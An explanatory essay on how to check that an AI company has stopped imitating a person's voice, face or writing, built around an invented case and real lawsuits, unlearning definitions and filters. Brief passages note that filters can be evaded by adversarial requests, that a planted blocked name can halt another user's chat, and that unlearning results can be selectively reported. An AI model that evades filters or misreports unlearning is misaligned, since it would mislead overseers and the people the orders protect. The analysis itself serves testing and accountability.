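# Verifying that an AI model has stopped imitating a specific person

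## How models come to imitate a person, and what orders to stop require

Many generative AI systems can produce text, speech, music or pictures in the manner of a particular person. People whose voice or face has been imitated have started going to court, and a court, a regulator or a settlement may require the company to stop. Checking that it has stopped is hard because a model that no longer produces the imitation on a plain request may still be able to produce it, and a casual user cannot tell whether it can.

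The *target* is the person the order protects. An *imitation*, or "emulation", is output that is presented as the target or that recognisably follows the target's voice, face, manner or writing.

In an invented case, Nora Velling has presented a late-night radio programme for nineteen years and writes a weekly newspaper column. A company called Ostrel sells an assistant that writes, speaks and shows a talking face, using models that Ostrel trained itself. Users pick a character from a menu. One character, "Nora After Midnight", answers in Velling's clipped and teasing prose, in a voice very close to hers, with a face that her readers take for hers. Velling never agreed to this. She sues and wins an order that Ostrel "cease to imitate Ms Velling's voice, face, writing or persona in any product or service". Thirty days later, Ostrel's lawyers write to say that the company has complied. The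 character has gone from the menu, but Velling doesn't know what else, if anything, Ostrel has removed.

### What training leaves in a model

A model, in this sense, is a very large mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The numbers inside it, often many billions of them, are its *weights*, and they determine how it behaves. Training sets them. For a language model, the kind that writes Velling's imitation columns, a training program feeds in a stretch of text and has the model assign a probability to every word or fragment of a word (a "token") that might come next. The program then adjusts the weights so that the token which really did come next becomes slightly more probable. Written out, training searches for weights θ that make this quantity small:

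L(θ) = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the tokens before it. The sum runs over all the training text. Each training step computes a small change to the weights that would lower L, applies it, and moves on to the next batch of text.

Suppose that 900 of Velling's columns were in that text. As training lowers L on those columns, the model gets better at predicting how long her sentences run, which phrases she overuses, and that she tends to close on a question. Training makes these improvements through small adjustments to weights that the model also uses for other columnists and for ordinary English, so there is no separate "Velling" file that an engineer could delete.

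A common kind of image generator trains on captioned pictures with random noise added. The model learns to predict the noise, so that it can later start from pure noise and work back to a picture that fits a caption. If enough training captions contain Velling's name, using her name in a new caption makes the result look more like her. A typical speech generator trains on recordings of thousands of speakers with their transcripts. It learns to treat the words and the speaker as separate inputs, and the speaker input can be a short list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds. Changing the list makes the same sentence come out in another voice. Music generators can also learn a singer's voice along with the style of the songs.

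Companies often train a finished model further on a small, chosen body of material, which is called *fine-tuning*. Ostrel might fine-tune its language model on nothing but Velling's columns, which would make its prose much more like hers. Engineers frequently leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, stored in a separate file. If the imitation comes from an adapter, Ostrel can delete that file, which isn't an option if the imitation comes from the main weights.

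Training changes the model's weights, but a *prompt* leaves them as they were. The prompt is everything that goes into the model at the time of use, usually including standing text from the company (a *system instruction*) placed before what the user typed.

### Where the imitation comes from

A model can imitate a person from its weights alone, using what it learned in training. A user can ask for a column on bus lanes in the style of Nora Velling, and the model will write it without being given any other material. The quality of the imitation depends a good deal on how much material by or about the person was in the training data, so a presenter with nineteen years of published work is easier to imitate this way than a private individual with a dozen photographs online.

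Imitation can also come from material supplied with the request. A user might paste in three of Velling's columns and ask for a fourth, or upload twenty seconds of her programme and ask a speech model to read a text in her voice. This is *imitation from a sample*, and it works even if the model was never trained on Velling's work. A speech model that can represent any speaker as a list of numbers can compute that list for someone who was not in its training data. The same ability helps novelists who want a consistent narrator and patients who are losing their speech, so a company will be reluctant to remove it to comply with one order.

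Imitation can also come from the product that the company builds around the model: a character with a name and a portrait, a stored voice, and a system instruction telling the model to answer as Velling would. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, describes the best-known example. In 2024 OpenAI announced plans to halt the use of one of ChatGPT's voices after the actor Scarlett Johansson said that it sounded "eerily similar" to her own. OpenAI maintained that a different actress had recorded it. If so, a product can resemble a person without using any material from that person. Companies can also build such voices with permission. In 2025, Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey agreed to let the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs replicate theirs. A licensed clone and an unlicensed one may be technically identical, so a tester who detects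 Velling's voice in a product also needs to know whether Velling consented to its use before concluding that there has been a breach.

"Nora After Midnight" probably drew on all of these at once. Its system instruction named Velling, which had an effect only because the model's weights already encoded something about Velling. Its stored voice was essentially a sample that Ostrel kept on its servers and attached to every request. When Ostrel deletes the character, it removes the instruction and perhaps the voice file, but leaves the rest of the system unchanged. A user who types a similar instruction may therefore get the prose back, and one who has recorded the programme may get the voice back.

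### The legal grounds

The law an order rests on affects what it can reach. In the United States the usual ground is the *right of publicity*, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. This right comes from state law, and *Court actions speak louder than words*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, says that some states recognise it. Tennessee went further than most with its ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), in force since July 2024. The act protects both a person's actual voice and a simulation of it. It also extends beyond finished recordings to anyone who makes available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. An adapter that Ostrel had trained on Velling alone would seem to fit those words well, but Ostrel's general assistant, which also drafts emails and explains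 tax forms, would not.

Congress may add a federal intellectual property right in an individual's voice and likeness. The NO FAKES Act would create this right, according to McDermott (2026) in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, and the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the bill on 18 June 2026. Online platforms would have to take down deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). A few senators raised First Amendment concerns in committee, but they believed they could settle these before a vote of the full Senate, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. The full Senate had not yet voted in mid-July, when Siler (2026) reported on the bill's progress in *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES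 Act*.

European data-protection law offers another route. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people require a company to erase their personal data on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, with an exception for freedom of expression. Recordings of Velling and a stored copy of her voice are plainly her personal data. It is less clear whether a model's weights are, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that authorities must decide this case by case. In any event, erasing data would not necessarily resolve Velling's complaint, which is about the model's behaviour. Ostrel could erase every recording of her that it holds and still sell a product that copies her voice from a clip that a user uploads.

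Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a copyright bill on 8 October 2026 that would forbid people to share realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent. It would give performers the same protection against imitations of their performances, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill follows a political agreement of June 2025. It allows satire, parody and political or social criticism, unless the result is misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe concedes that it will be hard to decide what counts as satire, and leaves that to the courts.

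An earlier draft of the Danish law was to take effect in July 2026, but the timetable has slipped and Stampe now hopes for the new year. On 7 December, the introduction to *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026), an article by a Danish lawyer, referred to the country's "new deepfake regime", which could describe an act that has passed or is about to.

Enforcement would run through the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal content. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), a person who finds an imitation notifies the platform and gives a precise and substantiated explanation of why it is illegal. The Danish bill would provide the legal basis for that claim. This procedure works well enough for a video on a social network, but it is much less clear that Ostrel "shares" anything when its assistant speaks privately to one user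 in Velling's voice.

### The Tokyo voice ruling

Japan had no precedent on the question when an expert committee of the Justice Ministry took it up in 2026. In July the committee broadly approved a draft report that placed voices under the right of publicity, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel Backs Liability for Unauthorized AI Use of Voices* (2026). Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice* (2026) reported that the final version, which appeared on 7 August, recommended protecting voices in the same way as portraits, and that the ministry wanted lawyers, rights holders and businesses to treat it as a guideline.

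The Tokyo District Court issued the first judgment on 30 September. Kenjiro Tsuda, an actor known for his deep voice who plays Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, had demanded that TikTok close an anonymous account named "Nanami" and remove its videos. The account had used a voice like Tsuda's to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends and paranormal phenomena. It had over 200,000 subscribers by November 2025, and viewers often remarked on the resemblance. The defence argued that the voice was AI-generated and merely sounded like Tsuda's, and that the videos had not harmed his reputation.

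The court ruled that the law still covered the voice despite this. Presiding judge Aya Takahashi compared a voice to a portrait in the court document, according to Yamaguchi, because both symbolise a person's individuality. The court found that unauthorised use with an obvious intention of exploiting the commercial appeal of Tsuda's voice infringed his publicity rights. A synthetic voice can therefore infringe in Japan, at least where the voice has a market value and the user is plainly exploiting it. This is one district court's ruling, and its reasoning offers little protection to a private person whose voice has no commercial appeal.

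Tsuda nevertheless lost. The account had already closed, and Amber V (2026), in *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda’s lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*, adds that the videos were no longer on TikTok's servers, so the court had nothing left to order deleted. The dismissal matters more for verification than the new right does. Tsuda's claim, as press reports describe it, did not concern the software that narrated the videos, and that software could presumably narrate more.

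### Orders name results

Most remedies elsewhere also apply to things already made, and none of those described here requires anyone to change a model. The earlier Danish draft let a court order that infringing copies be recalled, destroyed, handed to the injured party or removed from the medium that carried them, according to Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*. The Japanese committee discussed compensation and the removal of posts. CIPLawyer's *China’s first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024) describes a case in which a media company that owned the copyright in a woman's recordings had let others synthesise her voice from them without her consent. The court found that her right in her voice extended to the synthetic version, and ordered an apology and damages of 250,000 yuan.

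Orders occasionally apply to the model itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, on terms that required it to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. The order specified what to delete but left the company to work out how.

Courts have decent reasons for working this way. The imitation itself injures Velling, and a judge can recognise it without understanding model weights. Techniques also date quickly, so an order that prescribed one method of unlearning might hold Ostrel to it long after researchers had shown how to undo it. American federal procedure also requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail the acts that it restrains, and merely possessing weights that somebody might one day use to reproduce Ms Velling's voice is hardly an act in the way that imitating it is.

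Velling's order is ambiguous. "Cease to imitate" might mean that Ostrel's products must no longer produce imitations of her, or that they must no longer be able to. Ostrel has strong commercial reasons to prefer the first reading and to look for the cheapest way of satisfying it, but it could face contempt proceedings if it guesses wrong.

The company can respond in four ways. It can rename the character, removing Velling's name but keeping her voice and manner. Voice actors who sued the speech company Lovo alleged that it similarly sold their voices under invented names. The company can also filter, blocking requests and outputs that involve her. It can try *unlearning*, which changes the trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned her material. Or it can *retrain*, building a new model from the start on data with her material removed.

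Renaming leaves the imitation audible under another label. Filtering is *suppression*, which keeps the imitation from appearing but leaves whatever produces it in the model. Unlearning and retraining aim at *removal*, which takes the source of the imitation out of the model. But a filter can work better against imitation from a sample. A model retrained without any of Velling's voice can still copy it from a recording that a user uploads, while a filter that recognises the recording can refuse it. Ostrel may therefore have to both retrain and filter.

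## What counts as imitating someone, and what counts as having stopped

Velling's order lists her voice, face, writing and persona. To check whether Ostrel has obeyed it, a tester has to choose a way to measure each one and decide how much has to change for Ostrel to count as having "ceased".

### Measuring a likeness

The target's name is the easiest part to check. A tester can search the product's menus, system instructions and outputs for "Nora Velling" and obvious variants, but the search will miss any likeness that doesn't use the name.

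To compare faces, testers use software that converts each picture into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Developers train the software to produce similar embeddings for pictures of the same person. Speaker verification does the same for recorded speech. Both work best on material that could pass for a real person, so they may miss a cartoon of Velling that every reader of her newspaper would recognise.

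*Authorship attribution* identifies the most likely writer from a list of candidates, and *authorship verification* estimates whether one person wrote two texts. Both methods rely on habits such as punctuation, sentence length and the use of small words like "of" and "but". Subject matter also affects the results, since a columnist who always writes about buses is easy to identify by that topic.

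A persona, the mixture of manner, setting and history by which people know someone, is harder to detect because it can survive without the person's name, face or voice. In 1992 a US appeals court allowed Vanna White, the hostess of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, to pursue a claim over a Samsung advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig beside a game board. Viewers knew at once that the robot stood for White, though a face matcher would not have identified it as her.

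The best measure of persona is therefore blind recognition by people who know the target. Regular listeners to Velling's programme hear a mix of unlabelled clips from Ostrel, Velling and other presenters, and write down whom each clip reminds them of, if anyone. If they name Velling for 60% of Ostrel's clips and 5% of the other presenters', that is a problem even if the software finds no match. The question must be open-ended, because asking "Does this sound like Nora Velling?" would suggest the answer.

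Human similarity ratings are a poorer substitute. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), listeners compared speech with a sample recording of the speaker and rated cloned speech 4.44 on average, but genuine recordings only 3.89. Clones may have scored higher because they can pick up the sample's mood and background noise along with the voice.

Knowing facts about a person is also different from imitating them. A tester can ask a model questions to find out whether it can recite Velling's career, but the answers don't show whether it imitates her.

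### Scores, cut-offs and two kinds of error

Most of the software compares two embeddings, a and b, by the angle between them. The usual score is the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and higher means more alike. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while for (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0. Some researchers report the cosine *distance*, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a low number means a close match.

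A score becomes a verdict only when somebody picks a cut-off. Suppose a tester takes ten pairs of columns that Velling wrote and finds these distances:

0.12, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.28, 0.31

Ten more pairs each set a Velling column against one by somebody else:

0.22, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33, 0.36, 0.38, 0.40, 0.43, 0.47, 0.52

The two lists overlap, so any cut-off will sometimes treat two different writers as one (a *false match*) or treat Velling as two different people (a *miss*).

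| Cut-off (a match is anything below it) | Misses, out of 10 | False matches, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.265 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.32 | 0 | 3 |

It is better to fix the cut-off before anyone runs the test, because Velling's lawyers will want 0.32 and Ostrel's will want 0.21. More comparisons also produce more false matches. If Ostrel offers 400 stock voices and the speaker-verification system has a false match rate of 1%, about four voices will match Velling by chance.

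The invented distances are close to real ones. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) measured the distance between pairs of Amazon reviews by 2,144 reviewers. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. The cut-off that best separated the two groups was 0.265. A randomly chosen same-author pair was closer than a randomly chosen different-author pair about 96% of the time. That is good for a research tool, but a court might hesitate to find a company in contempt on that evidence.

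### How well language models copy a writer

Gupta and Ishihara used that cut-off to test six language models available in January 2026. They chose the 100 reviewers whose style varied least from one review to the next. Each model received three reviews by one person and had to write a new one in the same style about a different kind of product. Some requests were minimal, while others gave detailed stylistic guidance and told the model not to copy. Each model produced 400 reviews, or 2,400 in all. An imitation succeeded if it fell within 0.265 of the real reviews.

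Most of the models failed almost completely. Both versions of GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek 3.2 scored 0%, Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5% and Claude Opus 2.5%. On average, their reviews were at least as far from the target's as another person's would have been. Gemini 3 Pro did much better, at 32.5%, but largely by copying sentences from the reviews it had been given. Gupta and Ishihara counted 743 exact sentence matches under the minimal request, and 690 even when the request forbade copying. The same count within the reviewers' own work was 58. A tester relying on a style score alone would have mistaken the copying for skilful imitation, so testers also need to check for reused sentences.

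In a second study, *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) used less selective data, from 400 ordinary people who wrote news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. They gave six older models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and asked for a new version of that text. They then ran authorship verification software on the new version and the original. The software was right 88% to 91% of the time on pairs of texts by humans.

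| Type of writing | Judged "same author", five samples given | Judged "same author", no samples given |
|---|---|---|
| News | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Email | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The high news scores in the middle column are weak evidence that the models imitated journalists well, because the software also attributed over 93% of the news texts to the journalist when the model had seen nothing by that journalist except a summary of one article. The likely reason is shared subject matter, which is also how Wang and colleagues explain a similar pattern in their attribution test. Adding writing samples raised the news score by only a few points and roughly doubled a low score for blogs. Someone testing Ostrel should therefore run the same measurement on a model that has never had any Velling material, because only the excess over that baseline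 is evidence of imitation.

Neither study settles how well a model could imitate Velling, because both used people with no public profile and relied on a few samples and one request. Velling has published for nineteen years, and Ostrel could fine-tune a model on all of that work. More determined attempts can also do far better. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which attacks built on open models got impersonated text past authorship verification in up to 78% of cases.

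### Hard cases

Suppose Ostrel hires a presenter who works under her own name and naturally sounds very like Velling. Speaker verification may report a match, and listeners may name Velling. But nobody modelled the presenter's voice on anyone, and an order that silenced it would put her out of work. Kim and colleagues likewise acknowledge that protecting one speaker could take useful speech technology away from people who resemble her. A natural soundalike isn't an imitation unless Ostrel passes her off as Velling or cast her for the resemblance. A tester can't tell from the audio why Ostrel cast her, and would need the casting notes.

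Hiring an impressionist counts as imitation. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the leading American case, the defendant had a licence for a song but not Bette Midler's help, so it hired someone to sing it in her manner. The appeals court allowed Midler's claim. If Ostrel trained a voice model on recordings of a Velling impressionist, the model would imitate Velling without containing any recording of her.

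Parody must be recognisable to work, so it will score as imitation on nearly every measure. A court has to decide whether that imitation is forbidden, as with the exception for satire in the Danish bill, so the tester should only record the match.

Finally, a model may have learned Velling's whole biography without imitating her. It imitates her if it states facts about her life in the first person, as Velling, but not if it reports in its ordinary neutral prose that she has been on the radio for nineteen years, as an encyclopaedia would. The distinction matters for unlearning, because a model could lose every fact about her life and still write columns in her style.

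### The dispute over David Greene's voice

David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, the news programme of the American public radio network NPR, for nearly a decade. In January 2026, he sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a California court over the voice of an artificial podcast host. Google's NotebookLM turns uploaded documents into a podcast in which two such hosts discuss them. *Complaint* (Greene, 2026) alleges that the default male host has Greene's voice.

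Some of Greene's evidence comes from people who know him and recognised him in the voice. Journalists and users told him about the resemblance, and a reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, wrote that the voice sounded "eerily like" him. Nobody had prompted them, which counts in Greene's favour, but people who hear no resemblance seldom write to say so.

The rest comes from a voice-recognition company that the complaint doesn't name. The company gave a confidence rating of 53% to 60% on a scale from −100% to 100%, and it treats anything above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. A score above zero means that the voices are similar, and a score below zero means that they probably differ, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company also compared the artificial host with other NPR presenters and found little or no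 similarity, which suggests that the software wasn't just detecting a public-radio way of speaking.

Greene presents the rating as confidence that Google *trained* its software on his voice, and the testing company's chief executive drew the same conclusion. The test can't support that, because it measures how alike two voices sound, and an actor who naturally sounded like Greene would get the same score. Google's defence is roughly that this happened. It calls the allegations "baseless" and attributes the voice to a paid professional actor and the resemblance to coincidence, according to Neowin's *NPR host David Greene sues Google over NotebookLM voice*. A handful of NPR colleagues are a poor control for that possibility. A better control would be several hundred American men who narrate for a living, to see how many of them also score above 50%. The complaint's account of the test doesn't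 include this false match rate.

Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene's complaint was really about the copying of his recordings, which would be a matter for copyright law. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed and sent the case back on 23 July in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). He held that the claims concern Greene's likeness in the output of Google's system, not any copying that may have gone into it. He found them just like Midler's, "but with AI rather than a voice actor".

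In October a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, an objection that a former NPR host's claims about an AI voice would fail in law even if the alleged facts were true (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). The ruling doesn't decide whether the AI voice is the host's.

Training data may still matter as evidence of intent. *The Sound of a Lawsuit* (2026), by two partners at the law firm Weintraub Tobin, identifies Google's training data and its "knowing use" of the voice as key to the case. But if Google's account is true, its software has never depended on Greene's recordings, so there are none to delete, and retraining without them would not change the voice. Google would have to replace the voice to end the resemblance.

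### The free-speech objection

Velling's order is broader than anything Greene has asked for, since it also covers writing and persona. Columnists learn by copying other columnists, novelists borrow recognisable public figures, and comedians do impressions. Copyright does not protect style. An order against Ostrel would also affect its users, because the easiest way to comply is to refuse every request that mentions Velling, including those from a student analysing her prose or a critic mocking it. Judge Alex Kozinski made a similar objection to the Vanna White ruling in a 1993 dissent, arguing that if celebrities control whatever brings them to mind, everyone else has less material for their own work.

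Velling's side can answer that her order binds one company, after a trial, and leaves every human satirist alone. The court can also narrow the order to outputs that are presented as Velling's or that her audience would take for hers, and exempt parody, criticism and reporting. In 2001 the California Supreme Court drew a comparable line in a case about an artist who sold drawings of the Three Stooges, a comedy act. It protected works that add something substantial to a likeness, and held that his drawings added nothing substantial.

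This answer is convincing for voices and faces, where a good copy passes for the person, but much weaker for prose style alone. A clipped, teasing column published under a user's own name deceives nobody, and authorship verification makes too many errors to decide such cases. A defensible order would cover style only where the text also carries Velling's name or otherwise passes as her work.

### Five readings of "stopped"

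Parties who agree on what an imitation is can still disagree about what it takes to stop. "Stopping" can mean at least five things, listed here from the least demanding for the model to the most.

1. *The product is withdrawn.* Ostrel no longer offers "Nora After Midnight".
2. *Ordinary requests fail.* A user who plainly asks for Velling's voice, face or prose doesn't get it.
3. *Adversarial requests fail within a stated effort.* People who try hard to get the imitation back, with specified methods, time and access, succeed no more often than an agreed rate.
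4. *Nothing usable remains in the weights.* Someone who holds the model itself gains no real head start in rebuilding the imitation.
5. *The model is statistically what it would have been without the target's data.* Velling's material has left no more than a negligible trace.

Ostrel's letter to Velling shows only that Ostrel has withdrawn the product. Testing ordinary requests requires a list of plain requests and one of the measures above. Testing adversarial requests also requires set limits on the testers' time and access. An order might require that the model produce a recognisable imitation in fewer than 1% of attempts by ten testers with forty hours each and black-box access. If Ostrel promises only that its model "resists misuse", nobody can check the promise, because almost any system resists an attacker who barely tries.

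"Usable" also needs a measure, and the natural one is how much further training it takes for the model to imitate the person again. Suppose Ostrel's altered model can imitate Velling again after training on five of her columns, while a model that never saw her work needs two hundred. The altered model has then kept much of what it learned, even if it refuses every request.

Suppressing the imitation, for instance with a good enough filter, can satisfy the first three readings, but the last two require removing it. Velling has reason to care about the difference even if the imitation never appears, because suppression lasts only as long as someone maintains it. An update can break a filter, and a buyer or thief who obtains the weights can run them without it. Still, removal is harder to achieve and much harder to check, and a court mainly worried about what Ostrel's customers hear could reasonably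 settle for a demanding version of the third reading.

The parties need to agree in advance on what counts as having stopped imitating someone. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) survey methods for verifying unlearning in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*. They cite work showing that the same model can pass one criterion for successful unlearning and fail another, and they warn that companies could exploit this by publishing only the results that suit them.

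### The formal standard

The strongest reading has a mathematical definition. Let D be all the training data, D_f the forget set (here, Velling's material) and D_r the rest. A is the training procedure. It involves chance, for example in the starting weights, so running it twice on the same data gives slightly different models. A(D) therefore stands for a range of possible models, some more likely than others. M is the unlearning procedure, which takes a trained model and the forget set and returns an altered model.

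In the survey by Xue and colleagues, unlearning is *exact* if the altered model has the same probability distribution as A(D_r), the models that training without Velling would have produced. A looser version borrows from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much a result can reveal about any one person's data. It allows a small discrepancy, set by two numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models, both of these must hold:

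P[M(A(D), D_f) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D_r) ∈ S] + δ

P[A(D_r) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(A(D), D_f) ∈ S] + δ

The factor e^ε limits how much more likely any kind of model can become, and δ adds a small allowance to that limit. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

S can be any property a tester cares about, such as "produces columns that fool half of Velling's regular readers". Suppose that 2% of models trained without her would have that property by luck. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the chance that the unlearned model has it is at most 0.02 × 1.105 + 0.001, or about 2.3%. With ε = 5, the factor of 1.105 becomes 148 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. A company that claims to meet the standard should therefore have to state its ε and δ.

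The definition describes a procedure, so a tester can't determine ε from one finished set of weights. Ostrel would have to prove that its method meets the definition, and such proofs exist mainly for models far simpler than a large language model. Much practical unlearning has a weaker goal that Xue and colleagues call behavioural approximation, in which the altered model should respond to inputs related to the forgotten data much as a retrained one would.

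### "No data, therefore no imitation"

Suppose that Ostrel does meet the formal standard, by retraining. Its lawyers could then argue as follows.

1. A model can imitate Velling only by using what it learned from her material in training.
2. The retrained model learned nothing from her material.
3. So the retrained model cannot imitate Velling.
4. A company whose model cannot imitate Velling has ceased to imitate her.

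The first premise is flawed because it overlooks that a model can imitate someone from a sample. The second premise holds if Ostrel found all her material, and the last step is reasonable if no other part of the product supplies the likeness.

Kim and colleagues tested this with VoiceBox, a speech system that clones a voice from a short sample. They trained it on 50,000 hours of English speech and picked ten speakers to forget, with about twenty minutes of audio each. They then trained a new model from scratch without those ten people, gave both models samples of the ten voices, and scored the resulting speech for similarity to the samples. The original model scored 0.708 and the retrained one 0.687. Recordings of two different people score about 0.17 on this measure, so leaving the speakers out moved the score only about 4% of the way from the original model's result to that level. The original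 model also scored 0.649 for speakers who had never been in its training data, because it had learned from other people's speech how to copy whatever voice it was given.

The retrained model had perfectly unlearned the ten speakers by the formal definition. It would still fail the second reading of "stopped", because anyone with a recording of a speaker could get that speaker's voice with an ordinary request. The five readings are ordered from shallow to deep changes in the model, but a model that meets a deeper reading may not meet all the shallower ones.

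The first premise is less wrong for prose. Most of the models that Gupta and Ishihara tested could not reproduce a reviewer's style from three samples. When Gemini 3 Pro appeared to, it was often repeating sentences from the request, which retraining would not prevent. Removing a writer's work from training could therefore make a real difference if current models copy her badly from samples. It would make very little difference for a broadcaster, at least where the product accepts recordings.

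In his lawsuit, Greene uses the same premise in reverse, arguing that his voice could not be in the podcasts "without having been in the training data in the first place". But a likeness can also come from an actor or an uploaded clip. Showing that the voice is his therefore wouldn't prove that Google used his recordings, and Google couldn't rule out imitation by showing that it never used them.

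## Renaming and filtering: remedies that leave the model unchanged

Renaming and filtering, Ostrel's two cheapest responses to Velling's order, leave its models' weights unchanged. Either may be enough, depending on what the order forbids.

### When a new name is enough

Renaming changes only the words attached to an imitation, such as a menu entry or the title of a stored voice. It is a complete remedy when the court objects only to those words.

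OpenAI's video generator, Sora, launched with a feature called "Cameo" that let users add a person's likeness to their videos. The platform Cameo, where celebrities sell short personalised videos, sued OpenAI over the trademark. In early 2026 Judge Eumi Lee granted a preliminary injunction that bars OpenAI from using the word or any variation likely to cause confusion, according to Engadget's *Federal court rules that OpenAI must stop using the term 'Cameo'*. OpenAI disputes that anyone can own the word exclusively, and in March it gave notice of an appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Taking Trademark Suit ‘Cameo’ Label Ban to Ninth Circuit* (2026). OpenAI could satisfy the injunction by renaming the feature, and Sora could go on putting the same faces into the same videos, because the platform's complaint was that customers might confuse the two businesses.

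The writing assistant Grammarly had a related problem with its "Expert Review" feature, which gave users AI-generated comments on their drafts under the names of real writers and scholars. Some of them were dead, and none had agreed to take part. The company first offered to leave out anyone who wrote in to object. In March 2026 it withdrew the feature, and the journalist Julia Angwin brought a class action. Generic editing advice reflects little of anyone's style, so removing the names would have removed most of the offence.

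In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the company had already changed the speakers' names but nothing else. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage recorded scripts in 2019 and 2020 for clients they met on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. The clients, who turned out to work for the speech company Lovo, paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 and assured them that the recordings were for internal use. Lehrman and Sage allege that Lovo used the recordings to clone their voices and sold the clones to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". They say they found out from a podcast whose narrator sounded identical to Lehrman.

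In July 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed the plaintiffs' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. It allowed the breach-of-contract claims and the claims under New York's publicity and consumer protection statutes to proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc*.

The invented names did not protect Lovo from the publicity claims. New York courts have regularly dismissed such claims over characters with fictitious names, even where a character borrowed traits from a real person. The court distinguished those cases because Lehrman and Sage accused Lovo of taking their actual voices. It wrote that Lovo could not escape liability "merely because it appended fictitious names to those appropriated voices", and that a contrary rule would open a huge loophole in the statute. The names weren't false advertising, since Lovo had openly marketed the voices as synthetic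 clones of real actors.

The ruling assumes the actors' allegations are true, as courts do at that stage, so it doesn't establish that Kyle Snow has Lehrman's voice. It may also apply to only part of Lovo's business. The New York statute covers uses for advertising or trade, and the legal scholar Tushnet, in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, reads the state's cases to mean that it doesn't cover the underlying product. On that reading, Lehrman could object to Lovo's advertisements and tutorials but perhaps not to the voice that subscribers use.

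If Ostrel relaunches Velling's character as "Lena Late" with the same voice, the new name doesn't help Ostrel under the New York court's reasoning. If Ostrel also changes the voice and the portrait, and keeps only the clipped, teasing prose, its position is much closer to the older cases about borrowed traits. Velling would then have to rely on the express mention of "writing" and "persona" in her order. A tester can look for a renamed voice by having every voice on Ostrel's menu read the same sentence and comparing each result with Velling's recordings.

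### How filters work

A filter is a program that runs before or after the model. Suppose a user asks Ostrel's assistant for a column on bus lanes by Nora Velling, read aloud in her voice.

The simplest check is a *name blocklist*. Software puts the request into a standard form, for instance by removing capitals and accents, then searches it for entries such as "Nora Velling" and refuses if it finds one. A blocklist takes almost no computing power to run, and an outsider can audit it by reading it. But it misses unlisted spellings and requests that describe Velling without naming her, and it also refuses requests that name other people called Nora Velling.

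In late 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the chatbot broke off whenever it was about to produce certain names, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. It had earlier generated damaging falsehoods about both men. OpenAI presumably added the blocks to prevent more falsehoods, not imitation, but they showed the problems a crude filter can cause. Another blocked name was David Mayer, which many people share and which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. A David Mayer could hardly use ChatGPT for anything that mentioned him. Someone could also halt another user's conversation by planting a blocked name in a document that ChatGPT would read.

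Ostrel could instead train a *classifier* on labelled examples. This model would read the whole request and estimate the probability that it asks for an imitation, and Ostrel would refuse any request that scored above a cut-off, say 0.8. A good classifier would stop a request for "that late-night presenter who ends every column on a question" and allow one for a summary of Velling's views on bus lanes. But its rule is encoded in its weights, so an outsider can learn where it fails only by testing it.

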